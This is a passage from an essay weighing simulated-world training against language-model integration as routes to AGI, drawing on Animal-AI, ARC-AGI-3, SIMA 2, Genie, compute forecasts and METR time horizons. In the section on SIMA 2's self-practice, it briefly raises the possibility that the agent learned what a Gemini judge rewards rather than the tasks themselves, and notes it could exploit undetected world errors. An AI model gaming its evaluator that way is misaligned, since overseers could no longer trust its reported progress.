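Animal-AI, a simulated 3D laboratory first released in 2019, lets researchers give AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give animals. The agent is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It earns reward by touching green and yellow balls, which serve as food, and loses reward by touching red ones or taking too long. There are 900 tasks in ten levels. In the easiest, the agent only has to reach the food. Harder tasks test whether it remembers that food hidden behind a wall still exists, or whether it can use an object as a tool to reach food. In a 2019 competition, more than 60 entrants built agents for these tasks without seeing the tasks beforehand.

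In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put LLMs in control of the ball. They chose 40 tasks, four from each level, that 59 children aged six to ten had already attempted. At each turn, the model received a picture of the scene and wrote a short script. For example, a script could describe what the model saw, turn the ball 90 degrees to the left and move it forward ten units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each attempted every task three times.

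The models passed some of the tasks in the first two levels and occasionally succeeded in a few others. On most of the harder levels they scored close to zero. The children did better on every level, although their typical range of scores overlapped with the models' on four. None of the LLMs beat the ten best agents from the 2019 competition on any level. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference overall, though it brought GPT-4o up to the lower end of the children's range on the third level, which involves getting around obstacles.

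The controls probably account for some of the gap. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could turn around and miss a ball at its side. The models often lined up almost correctly and rolled just past the target. They could write at most 30 scripts per attempt, while the children steered continuously. The children could also learn from one task to the next, but the models started each task from scratch. These 2024 models were clearly bad at the tasks, but it is less clear that they failed to understand, for example, that hidden objects continue to exist.

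### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, removes most of the difficulty of steering. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions. It has to discover what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

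People can solve all of the games. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person. ARC Prize set this standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

LLMs did terribly at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often noticed a real effect of an action but formed a false picture of the game from it. Some abandoned a correct hypothesis or stuck to a wrong one. Anyone who agreed with Sutton that LLMs don't adjust to surprises could have taken this as confirmation. Even in July, the best verified score on ARC Prize's semi-private games was only 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

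Part of the cause was the settings used to run the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and let it condense long histories. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

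ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Results published | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
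| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with notes alone, 81.2%. ARC Prize values this version because it applies the same conditions to every company's model, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage under those conditions. But the last column seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

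At launch, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics for the model, so the 96% figure is best treated as approximate. Astra also costs far more to run than a human brain. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for the whole set. The $19,000 covers more than electricity, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Astra would do badly on the energy part of the embodied Turing test.

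Sutton had said that LLMs have no real expectations about what the world will do next, and make no changes when it surprises them. Astra, an LLM, wrote compact notes as it played on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. It was writing down its expectations and checking them, although it changed only its notes and programs, not its weights.

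Other systems show that this doesn't depend on one company's hidden reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test them against all its observations so far, and plan inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The developers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score, so some of the increase comes from extra attempts.

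*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. They had no separately trained exploration strategy, and nobody trained their weights on the test games.

Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of video to learn a world model of Minecraft. These LLMs worked out a usable model of a much simpler game in a single session, partly because they already knew how to write programs. Exploring and pursuing goals make up half of animal-like intelligence as the term is used in this debate, and LLMs acquired these abilities after learning language, largely by using it.

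The other half is perceiving and moving, which ARC-AGI-3 barely tests. Its games change only when the player acts, follow fixed rules and involve no chance. Objects in them don't slip or tip over, and a short program can describe the games completely.

### Theorems before housework

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, before the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of July. A model could therefore do original mathematics while it was still bad at simple games that ordinary people can finish. By September, OpenAI's agents had also proved the Navier–Stokes result. These abilities could not have arrived in this order if abstract thought had to rest on a system's own animal-like competence. A system therefore doesn't need to develop that competence before it can do mathematics, and probably doesn't need it for other work that people can do entirely in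 symbols, such as programming.

A defender could reply that mathematics is a narrow skill, as chess turned out to be, but this is less convincing now that the same kind of model can also write software and learn unfamiliar games. Whether AGI needs an animal-like stage still depends on which tasks it must handle. If they are only intellectual, it may not need one at all. But Spiegel thinks AGI should also be able to repair a car, and the theorems are little evidence about whether LLMs will be able to do that.

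The results on physical tasks are much less impressive. Lee and colleagues' models were poor at placing blocks in Minecraft, and Choi and colleagues' robot arm sometimes failed to put a cube in a box. Those systems are old or small, so current ones may do better, but neither came close to matching the ten-year-old in another of LeCun's examples, who can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher without practice.

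Writing down what each action does, the method that worked in ARC-AGI-3, may also not work for physical skills. An agent that has noted which button rotates a block can rotate it, but a person can't ride a bicycle just from having written down how. A robot could learn to balance by practicing in a simulator, as the drone Swift learned to race. That would be training for one skill, though, and it wouldn't require the robot's language model to have gone through an animal-like stage.

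Continual learning is harder to judge. Patel pointed out that every mammal keeps learning throughout its life, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the model's context to working memory. Notes and files can carry some information from one day to the next. They were enough in ARC-AGI-3, but each game is short. An employee who had to reread a diary every morning would manage for a week, but after several years the diary would be too long to read and would still leave out most of what experienced people know how to do.

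If notes prove inadequate, developers will need a way for models to keep changing their weights without forgetting what they knew. Sutton is trying to build such a method at Oak Lab, and developers might add it to a system that can already talk and prove theorems. Karpathy thinks developers should make language models more animal-like over time. If they succeed, AI will have gained animal abilities after language and mathematics, the reverse of the order in evolution.

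## Systems that put a language model inside a simulated world

In late 2025, DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, a Gemini model trained to walk, gather, build and fight in video games. SIMA 2 belongs to both routes. It acts in simulated worlds and can improve through its own play, as Cannell hoped agents would, but it starts with everything Gemini learned from human text. The more of its ability comes from play rather than from that text, the more credit the simulation route deserves relative to the integration route. DeepMind has published enough results for a rough comparison of the two sources.

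### From recorded games to a player that talks

The first SIMA ("scalable instructable multiworld agent") came out in March 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a shift from mastering individual games to following instructions in many of them. It learned more than 600 simple skills, such as turning left or opening the map. Its vision networks had already been trained on other images, but it learned language from scratch, using only the descriptions attached to recorded gameplay. It therefore understood only the vocabulary of those descriptions, and it couldn't write or reason in words.

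DeepMind built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller and faster Gemini models, because an agent in a real-time game can't wait long for an answer. The model receives recent 720p frames from the screen, the user's instructions and its own earlier reasoning, but no hidden information about the state of the game (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It replies with text in a fixed format, which ordinary code converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses on any of 96 keys. SIMA 2 is thus a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text as input and outputs actions.

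Most of its training data came from people playing the games. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other controlling the character. In the pairs, each instruction came before the action it caused, whereas a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do. The developers cut the recordings into segments with one instruction each and trained Gemini to output the player's actions. This is behaviour cloning, the method used to train VPT. They mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data so that the model would keep its ability to talk and reason.

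Recordings of play don't contain the player's thoughts, so they can't teach a model to connect reasoning with action. To fill this gap, the developers chose a relatively small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit what the player could see at each point. They call the result bridge data. The reasoning is made up, but it only has to lead sensibly to the action.

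Reinforcement learning was the last stage of SIMA 2's training. Each task combined a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that could check the result. Contractors explored the games and suggested many of the tasks, and the developers removed those that a person couldn't finish in time. SIMA 2 received a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about its surroundings.

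### Familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three research environments. It tested the agent in the same ten worlds, starting from saved moments it had kept out of the training data. In the research environments, software could check directly whether the agent had completed a task, such as lifting a cube. Commercial games don't usually expose that information, so the software looked for messages on the screen. When no message could show whether the agent had succeeded, five people judged the attempt from a video.

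The tests were stricter than DeepMind's tests for SIMA 1. Some tasks limited how much the agent could do after finishing, to check that it had detected that it was done. Others gave the agent a series of instructions, and it succeeded only if it completed them all.

SIMA 1 completed 31% of tasks in the training games, SIMA 2 completed 65% and people completed 71%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people already knew the games, but they often ran out of time when they played under the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds. Comparisons under those limits therefore overstate the agent's skill relative to people's.

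SIMA 2 did nearly as well as people at using machines and handling objects. It did less well at gathering resources, and it struggled with combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer escapes, the player has to chase it and make split-second decisions. Of the skills DeepMind tested, combat is probably the most similar to what animals do.

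SIMA 2's results in two games it had never trained on give a better idea of how general it is. It beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 1 managed only two of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 managed 26. Each kind had 15 starting conditions, though, and SIMA 2 presumably failed from many of them even on those 26.

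DeepMind also recruited experienced gamers who had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

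The researchers had to use players' first attempts because people learned so fast. After two or three tasks, a player had worked out the game's rules and layout and no longer counted as a beginner. SIMA 2 has a short memory, and none of its published results show it improving that quickly without further training. AdA adapted to new tasks about as fast as people, but only inside its own simulator. The SIMA Team also lists very long tasks, precise control and complicated 3D scenes among SIMA 2's weaknesses.

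### What text contributed and what play contributed

DeepMind tested ordinary Gemini models in the ten training worlds too, without training them on gameplay. Their results can be set beside the others:

| System | Learned language from | Trained on gameplay | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Internet-scale text | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini Pro | Internet-scale text | No | 7.0% |
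| SIMA 1 | Descriptions of gameplay | Yes | 31% |
| SIMA 2 | Internet-scale text, then gameplay | Yes | 65% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Gemini scores come only from tasks that software could judge, and SIMA 2 had bridge data and reinforcement learning as well as a better language model. The differences are still large enough to be informative. Training on gameplay raised Flash-Lite's score by about 62 points. The switch to Gemini probably explains only part of the 34-point gap between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, since the other changes must have helped too.

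In familiar games, training on play mattered more than training on text. Gemini Pro can presumably explain how to chop down a tree, but it could rarely carry out such tasks by pressing keys, even after the developers had worked hard on its prompts. These were 2025 models, and GPT-6 Astra has since done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3. But those puzzles wait for the player to move, unlike games in which a deer can run off while the player is deciding what to do.

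Training on text seems to matter more when the agent meets something new. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English, so this ability must come from Gemini. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that it should look for a red one. Reading text on the screen also helps. In The Gunk, an adventure game it had not trained on, SIMA 2 saw the words "absorb" and "hold" and worked out that it had to hold down the mouse button to use a suction tool.

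The Minecraft result is harder to interpret because Gemini had probably been trained on a great deal of online text and images about the game. This prior knowledge is an advantage of the integration route, but it makes Minecraft a poor test of how an agent handles an unfamiliar world. ASKA is a better test because much less had been written about it.

Dreamer 4's advantage over the agent trained from Gemma 3 also suggests that text helps an agent understand what to do, while practice and video help more with how to do it.

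Learning to play also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. Compared with the original Flash-Lite, its score fell by 8.4% on a coding benchmark, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These are relative losses, so a model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48% correctly. The SIMA Team calls the decline minor, which seems to understate it. But earlier researchers had found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation, and SIMA 2 kept that ability.

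SIMA 2 shows no sign that learning to move also improves a model's reasoning, an effect that people who agree with Brooks about the order of abilities might hope for. However, fine-tuning on unusual data often lowers reasoning scores, which could hide a small benefit.

DeepMind partly made up for SIMA 2's limits by pairing it with Gemini Pro. The larger model periodically processes recent video, gives SIMA 2 an instruction in words and writes a summary that it uses the next time. Together they followed a complicated diagram for building a campfire. They also followed a user's instruction to do the opposite of every later instruction, which requires remembering the first one. The design is modular, much like those of 2022, but one of the modules is trained to move around.

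### Practice without human players

Where Cannell would give agents a built-in motive, DeepMind had Gemini supply both the tasks and the rewards. The process works like this:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that the agent can probably manage, such as putting out a campfire.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100, taking account of whether the agent wasted any actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
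4. The developers add the attempt and its score to a growing collection, and train the next version of the agent on it.

The task setter can also give the agent more practice in skills where it scores badly. For instance, SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on crafting.

DeepMind first ran the process in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for hours. But a Gemini model gave these scores, and the agent had trained on scores of the same kind, so some of the improvement might have come from learning what earns high scores rather than how to do the tasks. DeepMind had adjusted the scoring instructions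 to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

A second experiment is more convincing. DeepMind let the task setter choose the practice tasks, then had people guide the improved agent through the early stages of ASKA. The agent, whose only training in ASKA came from its own play, got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a shelter exists, so the shelter couldn't have resulted from a scoring mistake.

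This is close to what Silver and Sutton want, but it still relies on human knowledge. The task setter learned from human text that crafting and building are worth practising, and the developers had told it to concentrate on skills that help a player progress. An agent driven by empowerment would have had to discover this itself. Janus's argument about culture therefore applies even to the choice of what to practise.

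### Worlds that Gemini helps to run

Commercial games are expensive to make and limited in number. DeepMind's Genie models are world models like Dreamer 4's, but they can generate a new world from a text description or an image. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes the third version, from 2025, as running at 24 frames a second and staying consistent for minutes. Users can change a world by typing while they explore it.

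SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way around Genie 3's realistic scenes. DeepMind then let it practise in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It hadn't practised in generated natural landscapes, but it also improved on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) calls learning in generated worlds "a major milestone".

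Practice in one kind of scene helped in another, which is an interesting first result. However, both kinds came from the same generator, and most of the tasks involved finding the way to something. Nothing equivalent to ASKA's rules checked the outcome. One DeepMind model generated the world and another judged what the agent did in it, so if the first produced something physically impossible and the second failed to flag it, the agent could learn to rely on the error.

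*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the next version in October 2026, which added sound and used Gemini models to help steer the world. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a model called Gemini Omni helps keep appearance and behaviour realistic, while other Gemini models interpret the user's requests and plan events. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies one of these other models as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which monitors the frames, plans a series of steps and checks whether each has happened. If a user asked for a storm to sink a boat, the model might plan for the sky to darken and the waves to rise, and then check that the boat had sunk.

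A language model can now control both an agent and part of the world around it, which makes it harder to use that world to test a plan. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If the caption is "the robot picks up a draughts piece", Genie 4 will probably show this, even if a real gripper could not do it. Earlier versions avoided this problem because Genie simulated the results of an agent's actions without being given the agent's goal, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

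Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated changes or as the user moves around. Popular AI reports that viewers of the launch videos spotted a castle tower changing from square to round and a motorcyclist gaining a helmet, although the prompt had specified no helmet. The model also supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. That may be enough to practise a short task such as walking to a mushroom, but SIMA 2 took far longer to build a shelter in ASKA.

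An ordinary game keeps a record of every object, so a locked door stays locked when the player walks away. Genie has to reconstruct the door from what it has already generated. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains that small errors in this process accumulate until objects change identity and layouts become incoherent.

This fault could mislead an agent in training. If hidden objects in its world sometimes vanish or turn into something else, the agent would be right to conclude that they don't reliably exist, but would then wrongly apply that lesson in worlds where they do.

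Measurements of these failures are still limited. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) gave Genie 3 a score of 66.67 for physics seen from a first-person view, compared with 51.52 for the best open model. Genie 3 also had the highest first-person memory score, 72.09. Across the models tested, memory declined more sharply than anything else measured as sessions grew longer. Most tests of such models last about 60 seconds or less, according to *LongWM-Bench* (2026), so little is known about how well they would work over an hour.

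Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". But Eric Hal Schwartz argues in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* that a convincing fake world doesn't show that AI understands the real one. *Visual Generation in the New Era* argues more specifically that visual world models learn correlations instead of physical laws, so they can imitate gravity and collisions in common situations but do badly in unfamiliar ones. Spiegel criticises how LLMs handle words in much the same way.

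The criticism is fair as far as AGI is concerned, but a training world can work without understanding anything, as long as it responds correctly often enough for the agent's skills to work elsewhere. Genie 3 seems to have met that standard for simple navigation between generated scenes. It is much less certain that it can do so for handling objects, where small errors in weight or friction matter.

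### Pokémon and robots

LLMs can also play some games with no training in how to move. In 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic streamed Claude playing Pokémon, and the developer Joel Zhang did the same with Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May. A harness sends the model screenshots and information from the game's memory, such as the character's position, and converts its replies into button presses. As in other agent loops, the model keeps notes, because a full game takes hundreds of hours.

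With language pretraining and an easier environment, an LLM playing Pokémon can pursue a goal for far longer than SIMA 2 has in any published test. The game waits for each decision, and the harness supplies some of the information the model would otherwise have to read from the screen. SIMA 2 has to read everything from the screen and react in real time, which Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, calls "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

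DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, introduced in 2025, use Gemini to control physical robots. Like SIMA 2, they are vision-language-action models, but the SIMA Team notes that such robot models have mostly learned from recorded demonstrations rather than from their own experience. DeepMind hopes that skills SIMA 2 learned in games, such as navigating and using tools, will eventually carry over to robots, but no published test of SIMA 2 has yet used a physical robot.

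Togelius is open-minded about this and says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". A robot doesn't face new menus and rules every time it enters a room, but to pick up a stone it has to close its fingers around it, whereas SIMA 2 only presses a key. The game handles the physical movement, which Moravec thought was the hardest part of the job.

### What each camp can claim

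Supporters of the simulation route can fairly say that Gemini learned to act through practice in simulated worlds, not from text. It completed almost none of the tasks before that practice, and some of what it learned worked in games it had never played. SIMA 2 also kept improving in ASKA after the human demonstrations stopped. But supporters can't use SIMA 2 as evidence that animal-like intelligence should come first, because it could already talk and do mathematics before it learned to act in these worlds.

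Most of SIMA 2's flexibility comes from language models, which supports the integration camp. A pretrained language model let it understand new instructions, and other language models set its tasks and judged its work, which would otherwise have required people or hand-written rules. SIMA 2 gives less support to the idea that developers can simply attach a body to an LLM. It needed training on a large collection of human play, followed by reinforcement learning. It still has trouble catching a deer, and it lost some of its skill at science and mathematics.

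DeepMind has merged the two routes in its engineering, using language models to build both the agents and the worlds they practise in. Cannell's version of the simulation route remains distinct because an agent in a simbox must have no information about a world outside the simulation, while SIMA 2 was trained on text that describes the world outside its games.

Sutton's objection to starting from human knowledge hasn't been refuted either. SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1, but that doesn't test the objection, because both learned mainly by copying people. XLand's agents and DreamerV3 learned without copying people, but nobody has given them the same tasks as SIMA 2. Silver's company may eventually build a stronger agent of this kind to compare with SIMA 2.

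## How long each route was expected to take, and how the forecasts have fared

Computing power, the supply of suitable worlds and the agent's ability to explore all affect how soon anyone could build the kind of agent Silver wants through simulation. An agent that learns by acting generates its own data, so every hour of experience takes computing power to run both the agent and its world. Developers also have to supply worlds that stay difficult as the agent improves. An agent that explores badly may learn very little from them, however fast its chips are.

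LLM developers started with most of their data already written. For years their pace depended mainly on how much computing power they could afford and how much good text they could find. They now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, using tasks whose answers a program can check. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much.

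Training language models on checkable tasks requires environments too, so both routes now involve the work of building them and the risk that skills learned in them may not generalise. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says progress on LLMs could disappoint if models become extremely good at everything people put into a training environment but not at much else. He thinks this is unlikely, because skills learned through RL already generalise to some extent.

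### Cannell's hardware forecast

In 2022 Cannell expected AGI "most likely this decade", mostly because of trends in hardware. He thinks researchers quickly use up the ideas that each generation of chips allows, so AI advances about as fast as computing gets cheaper. He also thinks brains are about as efficient as physics permits. He therefore expects Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, to end when chips are about as efficient as brains, and AGI to arrive around then.

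By his estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ operations a second, which was within a factor of ten of a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) in 2022. Memory was the bigger problem. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each takes about 10 terabytes, and a high-end GPU of the time typically held 80 gigabytes:

10,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 125 GPUs

Cannell therefore expected an early AGI to need about 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs. GPU memory has since grown quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes, so 35 of them could hold a brain of the size Cannell estimated, and a standard rack contains 72 chips. If memory had been the main obstacle, many laboratories could now build an AGI. Moravec's forecast, which Cannell cites, has a similar problem. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2028 on a machine that could do at least 10 trillion operations a second. By 2022 a single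 GPU could do about 100 times that at low precision.

Cannell correctly predicted how AI systems would share hardware. He wrote that 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, but only if the agents had most of their knowledge in common, because separate minds would take too much memory. LLM companies work this way, running many conversations on one copy of a model's weights. Cannell also doubted that a brain-sized AGI would think much faster than a person. He was probably too cautious, since he puts human experience at about 300 tokens a minute, or five a second, and an LLM can write 100 a second, though today's models may be smaller than the AGI he meant.

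His estimate of 100 to 1,000 GPUs was for running an AGI. He expected most of the cost of developing one to come from exploratory training runs and salaries. Companies now train single models on more than 100,000 chips. He also thought AGI would need either new ways of running large networks on GPUs or "neuromorphic" chips, which, like synapses, store a network's weights in the same place they use them to compute. Leading models still run on chips that keep most of their memory separate from their processing units.

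Cannell's doubt that transformers would scale to AGI "in current form" has held up worst. He expected written notes to help them only within tight limits, but models that reason in writing now prove new theorems. He could reply that these models differ from the 2022 form, and nobody has yet shown that the newer form will reach AGI.

### One lifetime or a billion years

Training an AGI takes far more computation than running one for a day. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that used "biological anchors" to estimate how much. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Two of the anchors mark the extremes:

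Lifetime: 10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (32 years) = 10²⁴ operations

Evolution: 10²⁵ operations a second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds (a billion years) ≈ 10⁴¹ operations

The first is the computation one brain does while a person grows up, and the second is the computation done by every nervous system on Earth since animals first had neurons.

The simulation route could need an amount of computing power anywhere between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Developers who already had a learner as good as a newborn's brain would only need to raise it once, but if they had to find that learner by breeding generations of agents and keeping the best, they would be repeating evolution. Cannell's estimate of 10²⁵ operations for 30 years is close to the lifetime anchor, though he assumes a faster brain than Cotra does. It fits his belief that the brain's learning method is simple and that researchers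 can copy it. Janus warned that finding such a learner by brute-force search would take far more computing power.

LLM developers passed the lifetime anchor years ago. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations (Cannell's post gives a figure ten times higher), and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 wasn't an AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough on its own. But GPT-4 learned mostly from text, and no developer has reported using that much computation to raise a brain-like agent in a simulated world, so the lifetime anchor hasn't been properly tested on the simulation route.

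Training runs would have to grow fourfold every year for 23 years to get from 10²⁷ operations to the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹, and nobody could pay for that unless computing became vastly cheaper. Engineers should need much less computation than evolution did, since they can study brains and adjust a network's weights directly instead of waiting for mutations.

However, the anchor counts only neurons, and a simulator must also compute the world that nature provided. Cannell argues that simulated worlds need little computation compared with the minds inside them, which is plausible for a human-sized mind. But a worm's nervous system might do only 10,000 operations a second, and simulating the soil around it would take much more. Anyone who starts with very simple animals, as Wilson proposed, would therefore use most of their computation on the environment.

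Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of about 5% and the evolution anchor about 10%. She gave most of the rest to anchors based on how much data neural networks of different sizes need. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

### A thousand volunteers and one child

Near the lifetime anchor, most of what the simulation route needs is a good childhood. Cannell's guess in the comment thread was that teaching a simulated child to talk might take ten years of data, perhaps from a thousand volunteers who each gave a couple of weeks. At first the numbers look fine:

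10 years × 365 days × 16 waking hours = 58,400 hours

1,000 volunteers × 80 hours = 80,000 hours

Paying everyone $20 an hour would cost $1.6 million, about 0.15% of the $1.1 billion that Silver's company raised. But Cannell also wanted the child to hear adults talk to each other, and keeping two adults with it at all times would take 116,800 hours.

The time required is a bigger problem. People talk at a fixed speed, so the simulation can't run faster than real time while they are in it. A single childhood would last nearly seven years even if the child never slept. Developers could run a thousand copies of the child for two weeks instead, but what adults say to a four-year-old depends on what it learned at three. The copies would have to keep merging what they had learned, and nobody knows whether a mind could develop that way.

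The calculation also assumes that one childhood is enough. Cannell equated GPT-3's training text with about 5,000 years of human experience, or 500 childhoods of ten years each. A simulated child that learned as slowly as GPT-3 would need 29 million hours of human company, or two weeks each from 365,000 people. A child that could see and act might learn faster, but developers would also have to try many designs, most of which would presumably fail. They could reuse recordings of the volunteers with later designs, but the recordings couldn't answer a simulated child's questions.

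LLMs offer a way around this that barely existed in 2022. They could play the adults at any hour, for any number of children, and faster than real time. The children would then learn to talk from a system trained on human text, so the simulation route would depend on the integration route for its language teachers.

### METR's time horizons

Progress on the integration route is easier to measure, and the best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert takes, and the model may be much faster. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

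p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the expert takes, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The original METR paper, by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 110 days. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

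A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. If the current trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working year in about 22 months, in September 2028. With the old doubling time of seven months, they would reach it in mid-2030.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it as quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

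The measurements are rougher than the smooth trend suggests. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date when the horizon reaches one year by only about four months.

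But a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth may have come from passing through this easier range, although models passed it before the latest acceleration.

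### Work that is harder to check

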